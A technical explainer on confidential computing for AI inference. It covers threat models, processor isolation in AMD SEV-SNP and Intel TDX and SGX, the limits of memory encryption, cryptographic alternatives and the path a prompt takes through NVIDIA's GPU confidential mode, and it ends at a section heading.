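# Confidential computing for AI: protecting data and models on hardware owned by others

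## What confidential computing protects, and against whom

Confidential computing is a set of techniques for processing data on a computer without revealing the data to the computer's operator. The processor, and in newer machines the graphics processor (GPU), isolates part of its memory from the machine's system software. It also signs a statement identifying the program running in that memory, and a customer can check this statement before sending anything secret. Cloud companies rent out machines with these features, and AI services can use them to keep prompts, answers and models hidden from the owners of the data centres where the services run.

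Security engineers distinguish between data at rest on a disk, in transit over a network, and in use, meaning in memory while a program works on it. Confidential computing protects data in use, which ordinary encryption leaves exposed. Disks and network traffic are routinely encrypted, but a language model cannot work on a prompt that ordinary encryption has scrambled. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic on the design of such systems, explains that inference (running a trained model to answer a request) consists of arithmetic on the actual values of the input and of the model weights, the numbers learned in training. A prompt that arrives over an encrypted connection therefore ends up readable in the server's memory.

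On a rented server, the memory belongs to somebody else. Cloud companies divide each physical machine into virtual machines, simulated computers that they rent to different customers. The host is the operator's machine and system software, including the hypervisor that runs the virtual machines, or guests. It has traditionally had "unlimited access to guest data", according to Reshetova and Bilbao's *Confidential Computing in Linux for x86 virtualization*, part of the Linux kernel documentation. An administrator, or an intruder who has taken over the host, can copy prompts, answers and model weights out of memory.

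### The main terms

Confidential computing protects data in use by running the computation in a "hardware-based, attested Trusted Execution Environment". This is the usual definition, from *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022) by the Confidential Computing Consortium, the field's industry body. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a computer that the hardware isolates so that the machine's operator cannot read or alter what runs in it. The consortium requires that outsiders be unable to view the data inside, change the data, or change the code. Protecting the code matters as much as keeping the data secret, because an attacker who could swap the program for one that copies every prompt would not need to break into memory.

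The barrier has to be in hardware because any software barrier fails once an attacker controls the layer beneath it. An application depends on its operating system, the operating system on the hypervisor, and the hypervisor on the firmware that starts the machine. A cloud operator controls all of these. If the barrier is in the chip, the operator has no lower layer to use and would have to attack the chip or the wires around it.

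TEEs come in two sizes. An enclave protects one application or a small isolated machine; Intel's SGX is the best-known example. A confidential virtual machine (confidential VM) protects a whole virtual machine, as AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX do. The French cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, in its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), weighs one against the other. An SGX enclave holds less code, which makes it easier to review, but programmers have to split their application into a trusted and an untrusted half, and the design lacks support for GPUs. A confidential VM runs existing software unchanged, at the price of bringing an entire operating system inside the wall. For large AI models the need for GPUs mostly settles the matter in favour of confidential VMs. (Usage varies: ANSSI itself calls both kinds enclaves, and so do some vendors.)

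Attestation is a signed statement from the hardware, which a remote party can check, identifying the hardware and the software it has loaded. The statement contains a measurement, which is a cryptographic hash of the loaded software or configuration. If the hash matches the expected program, the customer or a key server can hand over the decryption key, a step known as key release. A later section describes the procedure. Without attestation, the protection may be on, but nobody has proof of it. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *3 Degrees of Confidential Computing* (2026) treats moving a workload into a confidential VM without attesting it as the entry point for most organisations, but as falling short of the definition of confidential computing. That set-up does not stop data from being sent to a machine on which somebody has turned the protection off.

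The trusted computing base is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for the protection to hold. Confidential computing aims to remove the host's firmware, operating system and hypervisor from it. ANSSI divides what remains into a manufacturer's part (the processor, its memory encryption engine and its firmware) and a user's part (everything that runs inside the TEE). The agency warns buyers that cloud companies often place their own code inside a customer's confidential VM, such as the firmware that boots it, which means the customer must trust the operator again.

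### Three parties and two secrets

Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs distinguish three parties to an AI computation, each of which faces risks from the others. The data owner sends prompts and receives answers. The model owner trained or adapted the model. The machine operator supplies the computers.

A data owner fears that the operator, or the company behind the model, will read or keep its documents. A model owner fears that the operator, or a customer on whose premises the model runs, will copy the weights and run the model without paying for it and without the restrictions the owner built around it. The operator has no comparable secret at stake, and its concern is commercial. ANSSI notes that customers with sensitive data have hesitated to move to the cloud because the operator could see everything, so an operator benefits if it can show that it cannot see their data.

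A system can hide prompts without hiding weights, or the reverse. To hide prompts, the customer encrypts them so that only the TEE can decrypt them. To hide weights, the model owner stores them encrypted and has the key released only to an attested TEE. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a design in which the customer's encrypted connection ends at the operator's front-end server, which decrypts each prompt before passing it to the TEE. The operator can therefore read the prompts but not the weights. A provider that advertises "confidential AI" may mean this design, so a buyer needs to ask where prompts are decrypted.

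Whether the data, the model or both need protection depends on who owns them and who operates the machines. A hospital that runs a freely downloadable model on rented GPUs needs to hide only its prompts, because the weights are public. An AI company that installs its model in a bank's own data centre needs to protect the weights from the bank, which operates the machines. The prompts belong to the bank and never leave it. An AI company that serves a closed model to law firms or clinics from a rented cloud needs to protect both the weights and its customers' prompts.

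In that last arrangement, the TEE keeps the cloud operator out, but hardware alone does not protect the customer from the model owner, who supplied the program that handles the prompt and could have it log the prompt. Pattern Labs and Anthropic conclude that unless the customer can verify which program is running and audit where its data goes, it "must explicitly trust the model owner". They propose making the program inside the TEE a generic loader that contains no secrets, with the weights delivered separately as encrypted data. The model owner can then publish the loader's source code for anyone to inspect, including the customer, without revealing the weights.

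A model owner may even want to keep the weights from its own staff. The research organisation RAND has defined five security levels for model weights. The top two are for models that would be dangerous if stolen and that states, among others, are likely to try to steal. For those levels, RAND strongly recommends confidential computing where available, with encryption keys that the TEE generates and stores.

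### Which attackers a TEE is for

The consortium's modest goal is to make reading a TEE's contents no longer "economically or logically viable" for a machine's owner or operator. It concedes that doing so can still be viable for a state or a university laboratory. The table below applies that goal to the attackers an AI customer might worry about. In the last column, the reader can judge which of them has a reason to want the data.

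| Possible attacker | Is stopping it a purpose of TEEs? | What the protection depends on | A concern in your case? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another tenant on the same machine | Yes | Ordinary virtual machines already separate tenants; a TEE adds a second barrier | yes / no |
| The host's software, including a hypervisor under an intruder's control | Yes, the main purpose | Attestation, and software in the TEE that distrusts whatever the host feeds it | yes / no |
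| A rogue administrator | Yes | The same, and how much skill and effort the administrator brings | yes / no |
| A legal order to the operator | In part | Who holds the keys, and whether the order demands stored data or active help | yes / no |
| Someone with hands on the machine | Only for simpler attacks | The chip model, the vendor's stated limits and the locks on the data centre | yes / no |
| The AI service itself | Only if outsiders can check its code | Published code and attestation; otherwise a contract | yes / no |
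| The chip's manufacturer or its suppliers | No | Trust in the manufacturer | yes / no |

The row on administrators is the most disputed. ANSSI calls confidential computing the only hardware protection now on sale against a hostile administrator, but judges it "not secure enough" against one who mounts targeted, active attacks. It does protect against casual access. An employee who dumps a virtual machine's memory with an ordinary tool gets ciphertext, and so does malware that scrapes the host. An operator that assigns skilled engineers to attack one customer can do much more, such as interrupting the protected program after every instruction to watch how it behaves. Researchers have published such attacks for about ten years. Firmware updates fix some, but others require new hardware. ANSSI therefore advises switching on confidential VMs wherever they are available, but not relying on them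 if the provider itself is the suspected enemy.

Authorities disagree about which physical attacks confidential computing covers. In 2022 the Confidential Computing Consortium counted several as within scope, including reading out chilled memory chips, monitoring the wires between components and plugging a hostile device into a port. It excluded long or invasive work on the processor, such as probing it with an electron microscope. In 2025 ANSSI wrote that hardware vendors put all physical attacks outside their security targets. By 2026 the consortium was more guarded, saying that protection does not extend to all physical attacks and depends partly on the security of the data centre. The disagreement matters in practice because it includes attacks that use an interposer, a device fitted between a memory module and its slot. A buyer should go by the vendor's statement for the particular chip,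 because the vendor decides what to patch.

If a TEE holds the only readable copy of a prompt, an operator served with a legal order can hand over ciphertext and connection records, but not the readable prompt. An order could also require the operator to run altered software. Attestation would then show a different measurement and key release would fail, provided that someone other than the operator controls the keys. Many customers leave their keys with the cloud company's own key service. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that such a company could bypass its own access rules and decrypt the weights. It could do the same under a legal order. Section 19.6 of SecNumCloud, the French rulebook for trusted cloud providers, deals with exposure to non-European law, and ANSSI does not accept confidential computing alone as meeting it.

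A court can also order the AI service itself to keep or hand over records, as in the copyright suit by *The New York Times* against OpenAI. In May 2025 a federal court in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The duty to preserve new logs ended that October, but OpenAI had to keep those it had already preserved, according to the law firm Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* (2025). In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered the company to produce 88 million output logs, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). Memory protection does not cover these logs, because the service itself wrote them after the computation was over. A TEE would help only if the attested program had no way to keep a log.

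### What a TEE does not promise

Confidential computing does not guarantee availability. The host still allocates processor time, memory and network bandwidth and can withdraw them at any moment, which is why Reshetova and Bilbao leave denial of service out of the kernel's threat model. Moving a customer's keys to a second company, so that the cloud operator cannot reach them, can even make outages more likely. ANSSI observes that a failure at either company, or in the link between them, then stops the whole system.

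A TEE also does not fix flaws in the software inside it. A weak password or a flawed database query is as dangerous there as anywhere else, and a server that mistakenly writes prompts to an error log will still do so. Attestation does not catch these faults. Measurements mainly cover the program as it started, so an attacker who later breaks in through a bug leaves them unchanged, as the Confidential Computing Consortium acknowledges. An operating system normally trusts the hardware it runs on, but in a confidential VM it has to be more careful, because the host supplies much of what looks like hardware. The host can send malformed data to a driver, report a false time, or feed predictable values to the random number generator the system uses to make its keys.

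Confidential computing leaves metadata visible to the host. The three properties in the consortium's definition concern the data and code inside the TEE, but the host carries every message in and out. It can record who connects, when, how long the messages are and how long the machine works on each. For some customers, the fact that a certain firm sent a long query on a certain night is itself secret. Side channels can reveal more, through timing, memory access patterns, power use or ciphertext rather than through the data itself. In the consortium's textbook example from cryptography, a program works through a secret number bit by bit, doing one operation for each 0 and two for each 1. Anyone who can measure the chip's power use finely enough can work out the number. Confidentiality depends on there being no usable leak of this kind, but ANSSI notes that vendors exclude some, such as patterns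 of access to memory pages, from what they undertake to prevent.

Finally, a TEE does not stop anyone from copying a model through its answers. It protects the weights in memory, but the answers must leave the TEE, and a customer who collects enough of them can train an imitation. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list resistance to extraction from the deployed model among a model owner's needs, but isolation, encryption and attestation do not provide it. The owner has to limit or monitor queries. Monitoring is hard to reconcile with a promise that nobody sees the prompts, unless the monitoring program also runs inside the TEE and its output reveals little about them.

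### The alternatives

The most common alternative is a contract. Under zero data retention (ZDR), a provider promises not to store prompts and answers after it has served a request. Such a promise can matter a good deal in court. OpenAI told business customers with ZDR agreements that the 2025 preservation order did not affect them, because the company had never stored their data. The material that the newspaper wanted kept included ordinary API traffic, which OpenAI normally deletes within 30 days. On OpenAI's account, a promise never to store data held up better than a promise to delete it later. But ZDR leaves the prompt readable in memory while the model works on it, and the customer cannot check from outside that the provider keeps its promise. A customer can ask for a TEE as well as ZDR, to limit who can see the data during the computation.

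Owning the hardware removes the outside operator, but the customer must then buy and guard the GPUs. ANSSI recommends either this or choosing a trusted provider to anyone who fears a targeted attack by the cloud company. It also suggests using confidential computing on dedicated machines as an extra layer. Owning the hardware works best for models with public weights, because the owner of a closed model would have to protect its weights from the customer.

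Two cryptographic methods could protect data better than any of these, since they never expose it to the computer that processes it. With homomorphic encryption, the client encrypts the prompt, the server adds and multiplies the encrypted numbers, and the client decrypts the result. The server never holds the key, so someone who reads its memory can't recover the prompt. Homomorphic encryption is slow because each multiplication uses up part of an encrypted number's capacity for further computation, and the server must regularly restore that capacity through a computationally intensive operation called bootstrapping.

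The fastest published figures come from *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which took 94.5 seconds on one NVIDIA H100 GPU, and 25.3 seconds on eight, to read an encrypted 128-token prompt into Llama-3-8B, a small open model. (A token is a word or part of one.) Those times don't include generating a reply. Without encryption, reading the prompt takes roughly a hundredth of a second, since the GPU mainly has to fetch about 16 gigabytes of weights at over 3 terabytes per second, so encryption makes it several thousand times slower.

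Writing an answer is slower, because the model produces it one token at a time. Yu, Soto and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Cachemir* that the same model would take just under 100 seconds per token, based on timings of the separate parts on one A100 GPU. At that rate, a reply of a hundred tokens takes nearly three hours. *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (2026) reports 544 seconds per token on the much smaller GPT-2 for a system that also chooses each next token under encryption, so that the client can stay offline.

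The methods are improving fast. In September 2026, Fan, Chen and colleagues reported in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation* that a 128-token input took 366.4 seconds on one H100, compared with 1,651.9 seconds for a 2025 design on the same hardware. Two months later, You and colleagues published their result of 94.5 seconds. The set-ups differ in detail, but this is more than ten times faster than the 2025 design. It is still thousands of times slower than unencrypted computation, on a model far smaller than those that leading companies sell. Older models that classify text are closer to practical use. BERT-Base, for example, took 4.94 seconds on eight H100s.

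Speed aside, homomorphic encryption in this form protects only the data owner. The server in Yu and colleagues' design holds the weights unencrypted, so a model owner who rents the server is as exposed to its operator as they would be without the encryption. The method itself also doesn't let the client verify that the server ran the right model, which attestation is meant to show.

Secure multiparty computation divides trust among several computers. In the two-server version, the client splits every number in its input into two random-looking shares and sends one to each server. Neither share reveals anything alone, and the servers compute on them jointly by exchanging masked values. In *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026), one pass over 64 tokens with Llama-3.1-8B took 10.6 seconds and consumed 160 gigabytes of key material, which the system must generate beforehand and can use only once.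 Distance between the servers adds to the delay. For BERT-Base, *FuseFSS* reports a measured time of 1.1 seconds and projects 3.4 seconds over a local network and 9.9 over a wide-area one. The scheme protects the prompt only as long as the two servers do not pool their shares, and its security proof assumes that both follow the protocol. It treats the weights as public unless the designers add protection for them.

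For a chat service, a TEE is currently the only one of these methods that hides prompts from the operator of a rented machine while the model answers at normal speed. It can also hide the weights. A TEE is fast because it decrypts the data inside the chip, which also makes its security depend on the chip.

### How the hardware developed

Confidential computing grew out of trusted computing, which put a small security chip, the Trusted Platform Module, into computers to guard keys and record which software the machine had started. That chip cannot run a customer's own programs. According to ANSSI, an industry standard for mobile phones first formalised the TEE in 2006, but phone designs such as Arm's TrustZone gave a remote party no way to verify the code inside. Intel's SGX, available in desktop processors from 2015, could protect arbitrary programs and provided remote attestation. Intel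 had designed it for copy protection on single-user machines, and cloud companies then adopted it for servers that strangers share, according to a timeline on the security blog Unmitigated Risk. AMD released SEV, which encrypts the memory of whole virtual machines, in 2016. The first side-channel attacks on SGX followed in 2017, and in 2019 Google, Microsoft, IBM and Intel were among the founders of the Confidential Computing Consortium. Confidential VMs in their present form arrived with AMD's SEV-SNP in 2021 and Intel's TDX in 2023. These technologies protected work on the main processor, but large AI models run on GPUs. NVIDIA's H100, introduced in 2022, extended the protection to GPUs.

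## How processors isolate a virtual machine from its host

GPU protection depends on a confidential VM running on the machine's main processor. To support such VMs, AMD and Intel had to change how their processors handle memory. Encryption was only part of the change, because a hypervisor can do harm even with memory it cannot read.

### What a hypervisor normally controls

A processor manages memory in pages, usually of 4 kilobytes, and translates every address a guest program uses in two steps. The guest's operating system keeps a page table that maps the program's address to a guest physical address, which the guest treats as a real location. The hypervisor keeps another table, the nested page table, that maps the guest physical address to an actual location in the memory chips. The guest cannot read the nested table, and the hypervisor can rewrite it at any time.

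The hypervisor also has access to the guest's registers, the small slots in the processor that hold the values in use, sometimes including cryptographic keys. Whenever the guest needs a service from the host, or a timer interrupts it, the processor saves the registers to memory and hands control to the hypervisor, which can read and change them before the guest resumes.

Encrypting the guest's memory under a key that the hypervisor lacks stops it from reading the data. It does not stop tampering, since the hypervisor still chooses which ciphertext the guest receives. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026), in *AMD SEV-SNP*, a primer on AMD's design, describe four attacks that need no key:

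- **Replay.** The hypervisor copies an encrypted page, waits until the guest has updated it, and puts the old copy back. A guest that has just struck a stolen password off its list would find the password valid again.
- **Remapping.** The hypervisor points a guest address at a different physical page from the one the guest wrote to.
- **Aliasing.** The hypervisor points two guest addresses at the same physical page, so that a write to one overwrites the other.
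- **Corruption.** The hypervisor writes random bytes into the guest's memory. They decrypt to garbage, which may crash the guest or push it into a state that an attacker can exploit.

AMD closed the gaps in stages. SEV encrypted memory, and SEV-ES added encryption of the saved registers in 2017, but neither prevented these four attacks. In the white paper that introduced SEV-SNP, AMD (2020) explains that it designed the older versions assuming that the hypervisor might have exploitable bugs but was not malicious, and designed SEV-SNP assuming that the hypervisor is malicious.

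### AMD SEV-SNP

Encryption begins with the AMD Secure Processor, a small separate processor on the same chip that starts before the main cores and runs its own firmware. For each new confidential VM, it generates a random AES key and loads it into the memory controller, the circuit that connects the processor to the memory chips. The hypervisor cannot read the key in either place. Each VM's memory requests carry its identifying number, which the controller uses to select the key. Data is therefore readable inside the processor and its caches but encrypted outside. A processor typically has a few hundred of these numbers, so a host with more confidential VMs than that has to reassign the numbers among them.

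The guest marks each of its pages as private or shared, and the processor encrypts only the private pages with the guest's key. Network packets and disk blocks normally pass through shared pages, which the host can read, so the guest must encrypt anything sensitive in software before putting it there.

The Reverse Map Table holds a 16-byte entry for every 4-kilobyte page of physical memory, or about 4 gigabytes for a terabyte of memory. Each entry records the page's owner, the guest address at which the page belongs, and whether the guest has accepted it. Software cannot write to the table directly, so the hypervisor assigns pages with a special instruction. The processor checks the relevant entry at the end of an address translation.

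Ownership checks stop three of the four attacks. The processor blocks the hypervisor from writing to a guest's private page, whether to corrupt it or to restore an old copy. If the hypervisor points two guest addresses at one physical page, only one can match the address in the entry, and access through the other fails. The processor does not check the hypervisor's reads, because they yield only ciphertext. Newer AMD chips can also withhold the ciphertext, and a guest can make this a condition of its launch.

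Remapping is harder to stop, because the hypervisor has a legitimate reason to assign new pages to a guest. AMD's answer is to make the guest accept every page before using it. Asad and colleagues trace an attack through the mechanism:

1. The hypervisor assigns physical page X to guest address A. The guest accepts the page and stores a secret there.
2. Later the hypervisor assigns another physical page, Y, to the same guest address. The hardware always marks a new assignment as not yet accepted.
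3. The hypervisor changes the nested page table so that A leads to Y.
4. The guest reads from A. The owner and the address match the entry for Y, but the acceptance is missing, so the processor raises an exception inside the guest.
5. The guest has already accepted A once and can conclude that the hypervisor has swapped the page. It should shut down.

This works only if the guest never accepts the same address twice. A guest that responded to the exception by accepting Y would let the hypervisor switch between the two pages at will. AMD suggests that a guest accept all its memory at boot and refuse any more later, or keep a list of what it has accepted. If the guest follows this rule and the hardware enforces its checks, a guest that can read a private page "must always read the value it last wrote".

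Because its registers are encrypted, the guest needs a new way to request services from the host. An instruction that requires the hypervisor first triggers an exception inside the guest, whose code copies the few values the hypervisor needs into a shared page and checks the reply. AMD's white paper gives the example of an operating system that queries which features the processor has and how much space is needed to save the processor's state. If the hypervisor reports too small a number, the guest reserves too little memory and the processor writes past the end of it. To prevent this, the Secure Processor can vet the hypervisor's answers.

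The launch measurement records what the guest contained when it started. The hypervisor hands the initial pages to the Secure Processor, which updates a running hash, or digest, for each one:

new digest = SHA-384(old digest, SHA-384(page contents), guest address, page type, permissions)

Each digest includes the one before it, so altering a byte, moving a page or loading the pages in another order changes the final value. The initial image arrives unencrypted, so it must not contain secrets. In a typical set-up where the host supplies the Linux kernel directly, the measurement covers the virtual machine's firmware, the kernel and its command line, a small start-up file system, and the processor's initial state.

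The measurement does not cover anything the guest loads afterwards, which for an AI service usually includes the inference program and the model weights. A deployer can extend this coverage to the disk by putting a hash of the disk image on the measured command line and having the kernel check each disk block against it. The owner can also sign the expected measurement in advance, and the Secure Processor then will not start a guest that does not match. A later section explains how a remote customer checks the measurement.

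### Intel TDX

Intel assigns much of the same work to software. A program called the TDX module runs between the hypervisor and the confidential VMs, which Intel calls trust domains. It uses a special processor mode and a reserved memory range, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *Intel Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)*. The hypervisor still controls when a trust domain runs and how much memory it gets, but it must call the module to carry out each step. When a trust domain pauses, the module saves its registers where the hypervisor cannot access them, then returns control to the hypervisor.

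Each trust domain has its own memory encryption key. The processor selects the key using a key number in the upper bits of the physical address. It reserves some key numbers for the module's special mode and rejects them in any other mode, so the hypervisor cannot form an address that would decrypt a guest's memory.

Intel uses private page tables to prevent remapping, where AMD uses an acceptance test. The hypervisor keeps an ordinary table for the pages that a guest shares with it. For private pages, the module maintains a separate table, the Secure EPT, encrypted with the guest's key. Under the module's specification (Intel, 2025), the hypervisor supplies the memory for this table but has no access to its contents. The module also keeps a record of every physical page it manages, so it can reject an attempt to assign the same page to two guests. The hypervisor can therefore remap a private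 page only through the module.

AMD's processor blocks hostile writes to a guest's memory, while Intel servers let the hypervisor overwrite the memory but prevent the guest from using the result. Intel's hardware keeps an ownership bit for each 64-byte line of memory, showing whether the last write used a private key. As a result, according to Intel's technical paper on memory protection (2026), a guest that reads a line the hypervisor has overwritten gets an error, and a hypervisor that reads a guest's line gets a fixed pattern instead of the ciphertext.

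TDX measures the launch much as AMD does. While the hypervisor adds the first pages, the module accumulates a SHA-384 hash in a register called MRTD and finalises it before the guest runs. These pages typically hold only virtual firmware and some empty working space, and the guest loads most of its code later. TDX therefore adds run-time measurement registers (RTMRs). Guest software can extend an RTMR, replacing its value with a hash of the old value and the new item, but cannot set it to a value of its choice. The firmware can record the kernel this way before starting it, and the kernel can record the inference program. The record is reliable only if the software making it is, because a compromised kernel can leave things out.

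An AMD guest can keep a similar record in a virtual version of the security chip found in ordinary computers. SEV-SNP has four privilege levels inside the guest, and the virtual chip can run at the highest one, where malware in the guest's operating system cannot alter it.

### Intel SGX and Arm CCA

SGX protects a region of memory, called an enclave, inside one application. Costan and Devadas's *Intel SGX Explained* describes its aim as protecting a computation even when the kernel and the hypervisor are both malicious. The operating system still schedules the application and manages its memory, but the processor blocks any code outside the enclave from accessing the enclave's pages. Enclaves on a machine share one encryption key, and access checks inside the processor isolate them from each other.

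The programmer decides what goes into the enclave and must treat everything else as hostile, including the rest of the same application. Intel's developer guide for SGX warns that outside code supplies the inputs to every call into the enclave, and that when the enclave calls an outside function, for instance to read a file, that function may not do what it should. Anyone can also load a copy of the enclave and probe it for weaknesses. Developers can avoid much of the work of splitting an application by putting all of it in an enclave, but they must then also trust any support code they add.

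Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA) adds protected virtual machines called realms, which a cloud company can create and destroy as customers come and go. Arm's older TrustZone divides a processor into a normal world and a secure world, and the platform's vendor typically owns the secure one. This suits a few fixed services, but Linaro, an engineering company that works on Arm software, points out that it cannot support many tenants who distrust each other and the host.

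CCA is an optional feature of the Armv9.2 architecture, as WikiChip Fuse's *Arm Introduces Its Confidential Compute Architecture* explains, so an Arm server with that architecture does not necessarily have it. When Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, tested a verification tool on all four designs, no production hardware with CCA was available, and the CCA tests ran in an emulator. A buyer who needs a confidential VM enforced by the processor is for now choosing between AMD and Intel. (Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, covered in the section on cloud companies, rely on Amazon's own hypervisor instead.)

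### Why the same value encrypts the same way

Current server processors use deterministic memory encryption: the same data, written to the same address under the same key, always produces the same ciphertext. Intel's chips and recent AMD chips use a standard method called AES-XTS, which encrypts memory in blocks of 16 bytes. The processor derives a value *T*, the tweak, by encrypting the address, and combines it with the data before and after encryption:

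ciphertext = AES(data ⊕ *T*) ⊕ *T*

Here ⊕ combines two values bit by bit. The tweak gives equal values different ciphertexts at different addresses, so a block that an attacker moves elsewhere decrypts to garbage. But the formula includes no value that changes with every write. Suppose a clinic's program writes its assessment of each patient to the same block of memory. The ciphertexts below are invented and shortened.

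| Write | Address | Value | Ciphertext |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient 1 | A | urgent | 7C 1F … |
| Patient 2 | A | routine | E2 90 … |
| Patient 3 | A | urgent | 7C 1F … |
| Copy of patient 3's result | B | urgent | 35 D8 … |

Anyone who can watch address A learns that patients 1 and 3 received the same assessment. If they already know that patient 1 was urgent, they can tell that patient 3 was too, without the key. With enough observations, they can build a dictionary that matches each ciphertext at that address to its plaintext. The section on hardware attacks describes how researchers have exploited this.

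Early SGX avoided this weakness by varying the tweak on every write, so the entries for patients 1 and 3 would have looked unrelated. This is difficult because the processor must keep a record of the tweak it used for each piece of memory and prevent anyone from restoring an older version of that record. Early SGX used a tree of counters and checks, stored mostly in ordinary memory, with the top level on the chip. If someone restored an old page together with its old counter, the check one level up would fail.

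Intel gave up the tree because of its overhead. Johnson, Makaram and colleagues (2021) explain in *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* that fetching the tree's levels used up memory bandwidth and slowed programs that relied heavily on protected memory. The tree also took up memory, and each additional level extended the protected area only eightfold. When Intel switched to AES-XTS, it raised the maximum protected area from 256 megabytes to 512 gigabytes per processor. With the tree, that 2,048-fold increase would have required four more levels.

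Early SGX's memory limit was prohibitive for AI. The weights of Llama-3-8B take up about 16 gigabytes, some sixty times the size of the whole protected area. A model also reads most or all of its weights for each token it writes, so any extra memory traffic slows it down directly. Without the tree, each memory operation has only a small delay.

The tradeoff was less protection against people with physical access to the memory. The table compares what Intel intended each scheme to prevent, based on Johnson and colleagues and Intel's 2026 paper.

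| Attack | Early SGX | Server SGX and TDX, basic mode | Server SGX and TDX with cryptographic integrity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software reads, alters or replays memory | Prevented | Prevented | Prevented |
| Physical attacker reads memory | Prevented | Only if the attacker sees each ciphertext once | Only if the attacker sees each ciphertext once |
| Physical attacker alters memory | Prevented | Not prevented | Partly prevented |
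| Physical attacker replays old memory | Prevented | Not prevented | Not prevented |

Cryptographic integrity adds a short authentication code to each 64-byte line of memory, and the processor checks the code when it reads the line back. This check can't detect replay, because an attacker can restore the old code along with the old data. The codes occupy space that server memory otherwise uses for correcting errors, so enabling cryptographic integrity makes the memory somewhat less reliable. Intel (2025) lists the feature as available on fifth-generation Xeon processors and on Xeon 6 models with performance cores. A buyer who wants it should ask whether the operator has enabled it.

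AMD made a similar choice. Its white paper lists the analysis of removed memory chips among the attacks SEV-SNP can block, but leaves attacks on the memory bus of a running machine out of scope. Sakurai notes that ending deterministic encryption would require changing the encryption engine inside the processor, so a firmware update is unlikely to fix existing machines.

### Choosing for an AI workload

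A model that runs on GPUs needs a confidential VM, as the first section explains. Applications run in a confidential VM unchanged. *Hardware VM Isolation in the Cloud*, an article on SEV-SNP in *Communications of the ACM*, gives the example of a web server that does not need recompiling. However, the operating system and hypervisor must support the technology, so a deployer should start from a system image that the cloud company or Linux distributor lists as compatible.

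An older operating system can still run in a confidential VM if a paravisor, a layer inside the VM, handles the new protocols for it. The customer then has to trust the paravisor's code. Microsoft supplies a paravisor on its Azure cloud, so there the code comes from the operator.

The drawback is the amount of code to trust. With SGX, that is the processor's own code and whatever the developer put into the enclave. With SEV-SNP, it includes the Secure Processor's firmware, and with TDX, the TDX module. Both also require trusting everything inside the guest: virtual firmware, kernel, drivers, system services, libraries and the inference server.

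SGX is still a reasonable option for a small component that needs no GPU, such as a service that stores keys and releases them to attested machines. For the inference server, the deployer can instead shrink the guest by removing remote login, unused drivers and general-purpose logging from its system image. This leaves attackers less to exploit and reviewers less to read.

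## How the protection reaches the GPU

A confidential VM protects memory attached to the main processor, but a large model runs mostly on the GPU. The GPU has its own memory, where the weights and the customer's text must be readable during computation. A bus called PCIe connects the GPU to the processor, and the host can normally read the GPU's memory and control registers over that bus. An operator who cannot read the VM's memory could therefore copy the weights from the GPU once the VM has sent them there.

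The VM's own defences also obstruct the GPU. Devices usually fetch data by direct memory access (DMA), without involving the processor's cores. A confidential VM treats all devices as untrusted, so the hardware blocks DMA to its private pages. A protected GPU therefore needs a barrier against the host and a safe way to exchange data with the VM over a bus that the host controls.

NVIDIA provides both in its GPU confidential mode, which it introduced with the Hopper generation (H100 and H200) and continued in Blackwell (B200 and B300). However, the small Blackwell chip in NVIDIA's DGX Spark desktop machine lacks the mode, according to a reply in the developer forum thread *Confidential computing support for DGX Spark / GB10*.

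NVIDIA leaves much of the design undocumented. The most detailed outside account is *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), first titled *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*. Gu, Valdez and colleagues at IBM Research and Ohio State University modified NVIDIA's open-source drivers to record what happened on an H100, intercepted calls from the closed-source parts, and compared the results with NVIDIA's patents.

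### The path of one prompt

Suppose a clinic sends a prompt to a model on a rented machine. The prompt takes this route:

1. The prompt arrives over an encrypted connection. The inference server, inside the confidential VM, decrypts it in private memory and converts it to tokens.
2. NVIDIA's driver software in the VM encrypts the tokens with a key that it shares with the GPU. It adds an authentication tag and writes the result to a bounce buffer, which is shared memory that the host can also read.
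3. A copy engine, a circuit on the GPU that moves data, fetches the ciphertext over PCIe by DMA.
4. The copy engine checks the tag, decrypts the tokens and writes them to the protected part of GPU memory.
5. The GPU computes the next token. The model weights are already in protected memory, having come by the same route when the server loaded the model.
6. The copy engine encrypts the new token with a second key, reserved for traffic in this direction, and writes it to a bounce buffer. The driver checks and decrypts it in the VM's private memory.
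7. The server encrypts the answer for the clinic and sends it.

The GPU and the VM repeat steps 5 and 6 as the model writes its answer. The host carries every message but sees only ciphertext.

Gu and colleagues had to infer part of this route because CUDA, NVIDIA's software for running programs on GPUs, is closed-source. They saw it request keys and call encryption routines but could not follow the data all the way. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) provides more direct evidence. Asad and Grunseid copied 8.25 GiB from a B200 to a confidential VM and recorded 17,505 decryption calls, which processed 8.44 GiB in total, so the driver had evidently decrypted the whole transfer.

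Unlike the memory encryption in the previous section, the encryption on the bus varies with every message. It uses AES-GCM, which combines the key with a counter that increases with each message. If the clinic sends "urgent" twice, the two ciphertexts look unrelated. The VM and the GPU each keep their own count, so if the host replays an old message, the authentication tag no longer matches and decryption fails.

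When the counter runs out, the two sides need a new key. NVIDIA's August release notes (NVIDIA, 2025) list automatic key replacement as unsupported on Blackwell and in Hopper's eight-GPU mode. In the Hopper mode, the application crashes when the counter runs out, and the user has to restart the VM to get new keys. Other driver versions may have removed this limit, so it is worth checking the installed version before planning a service that runs for months.

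Most programs run unchanged because the driver handles the bounce buffers, but NVIDIA lists CUDA functions that fail in confidential mode, including those that register a program's existing memory for direct access by the GPU. Passing data through the bounce buffers also slows transfers, although computation inside the GPU runs at almost full speed.

### The firewall, the command processor and the session keys

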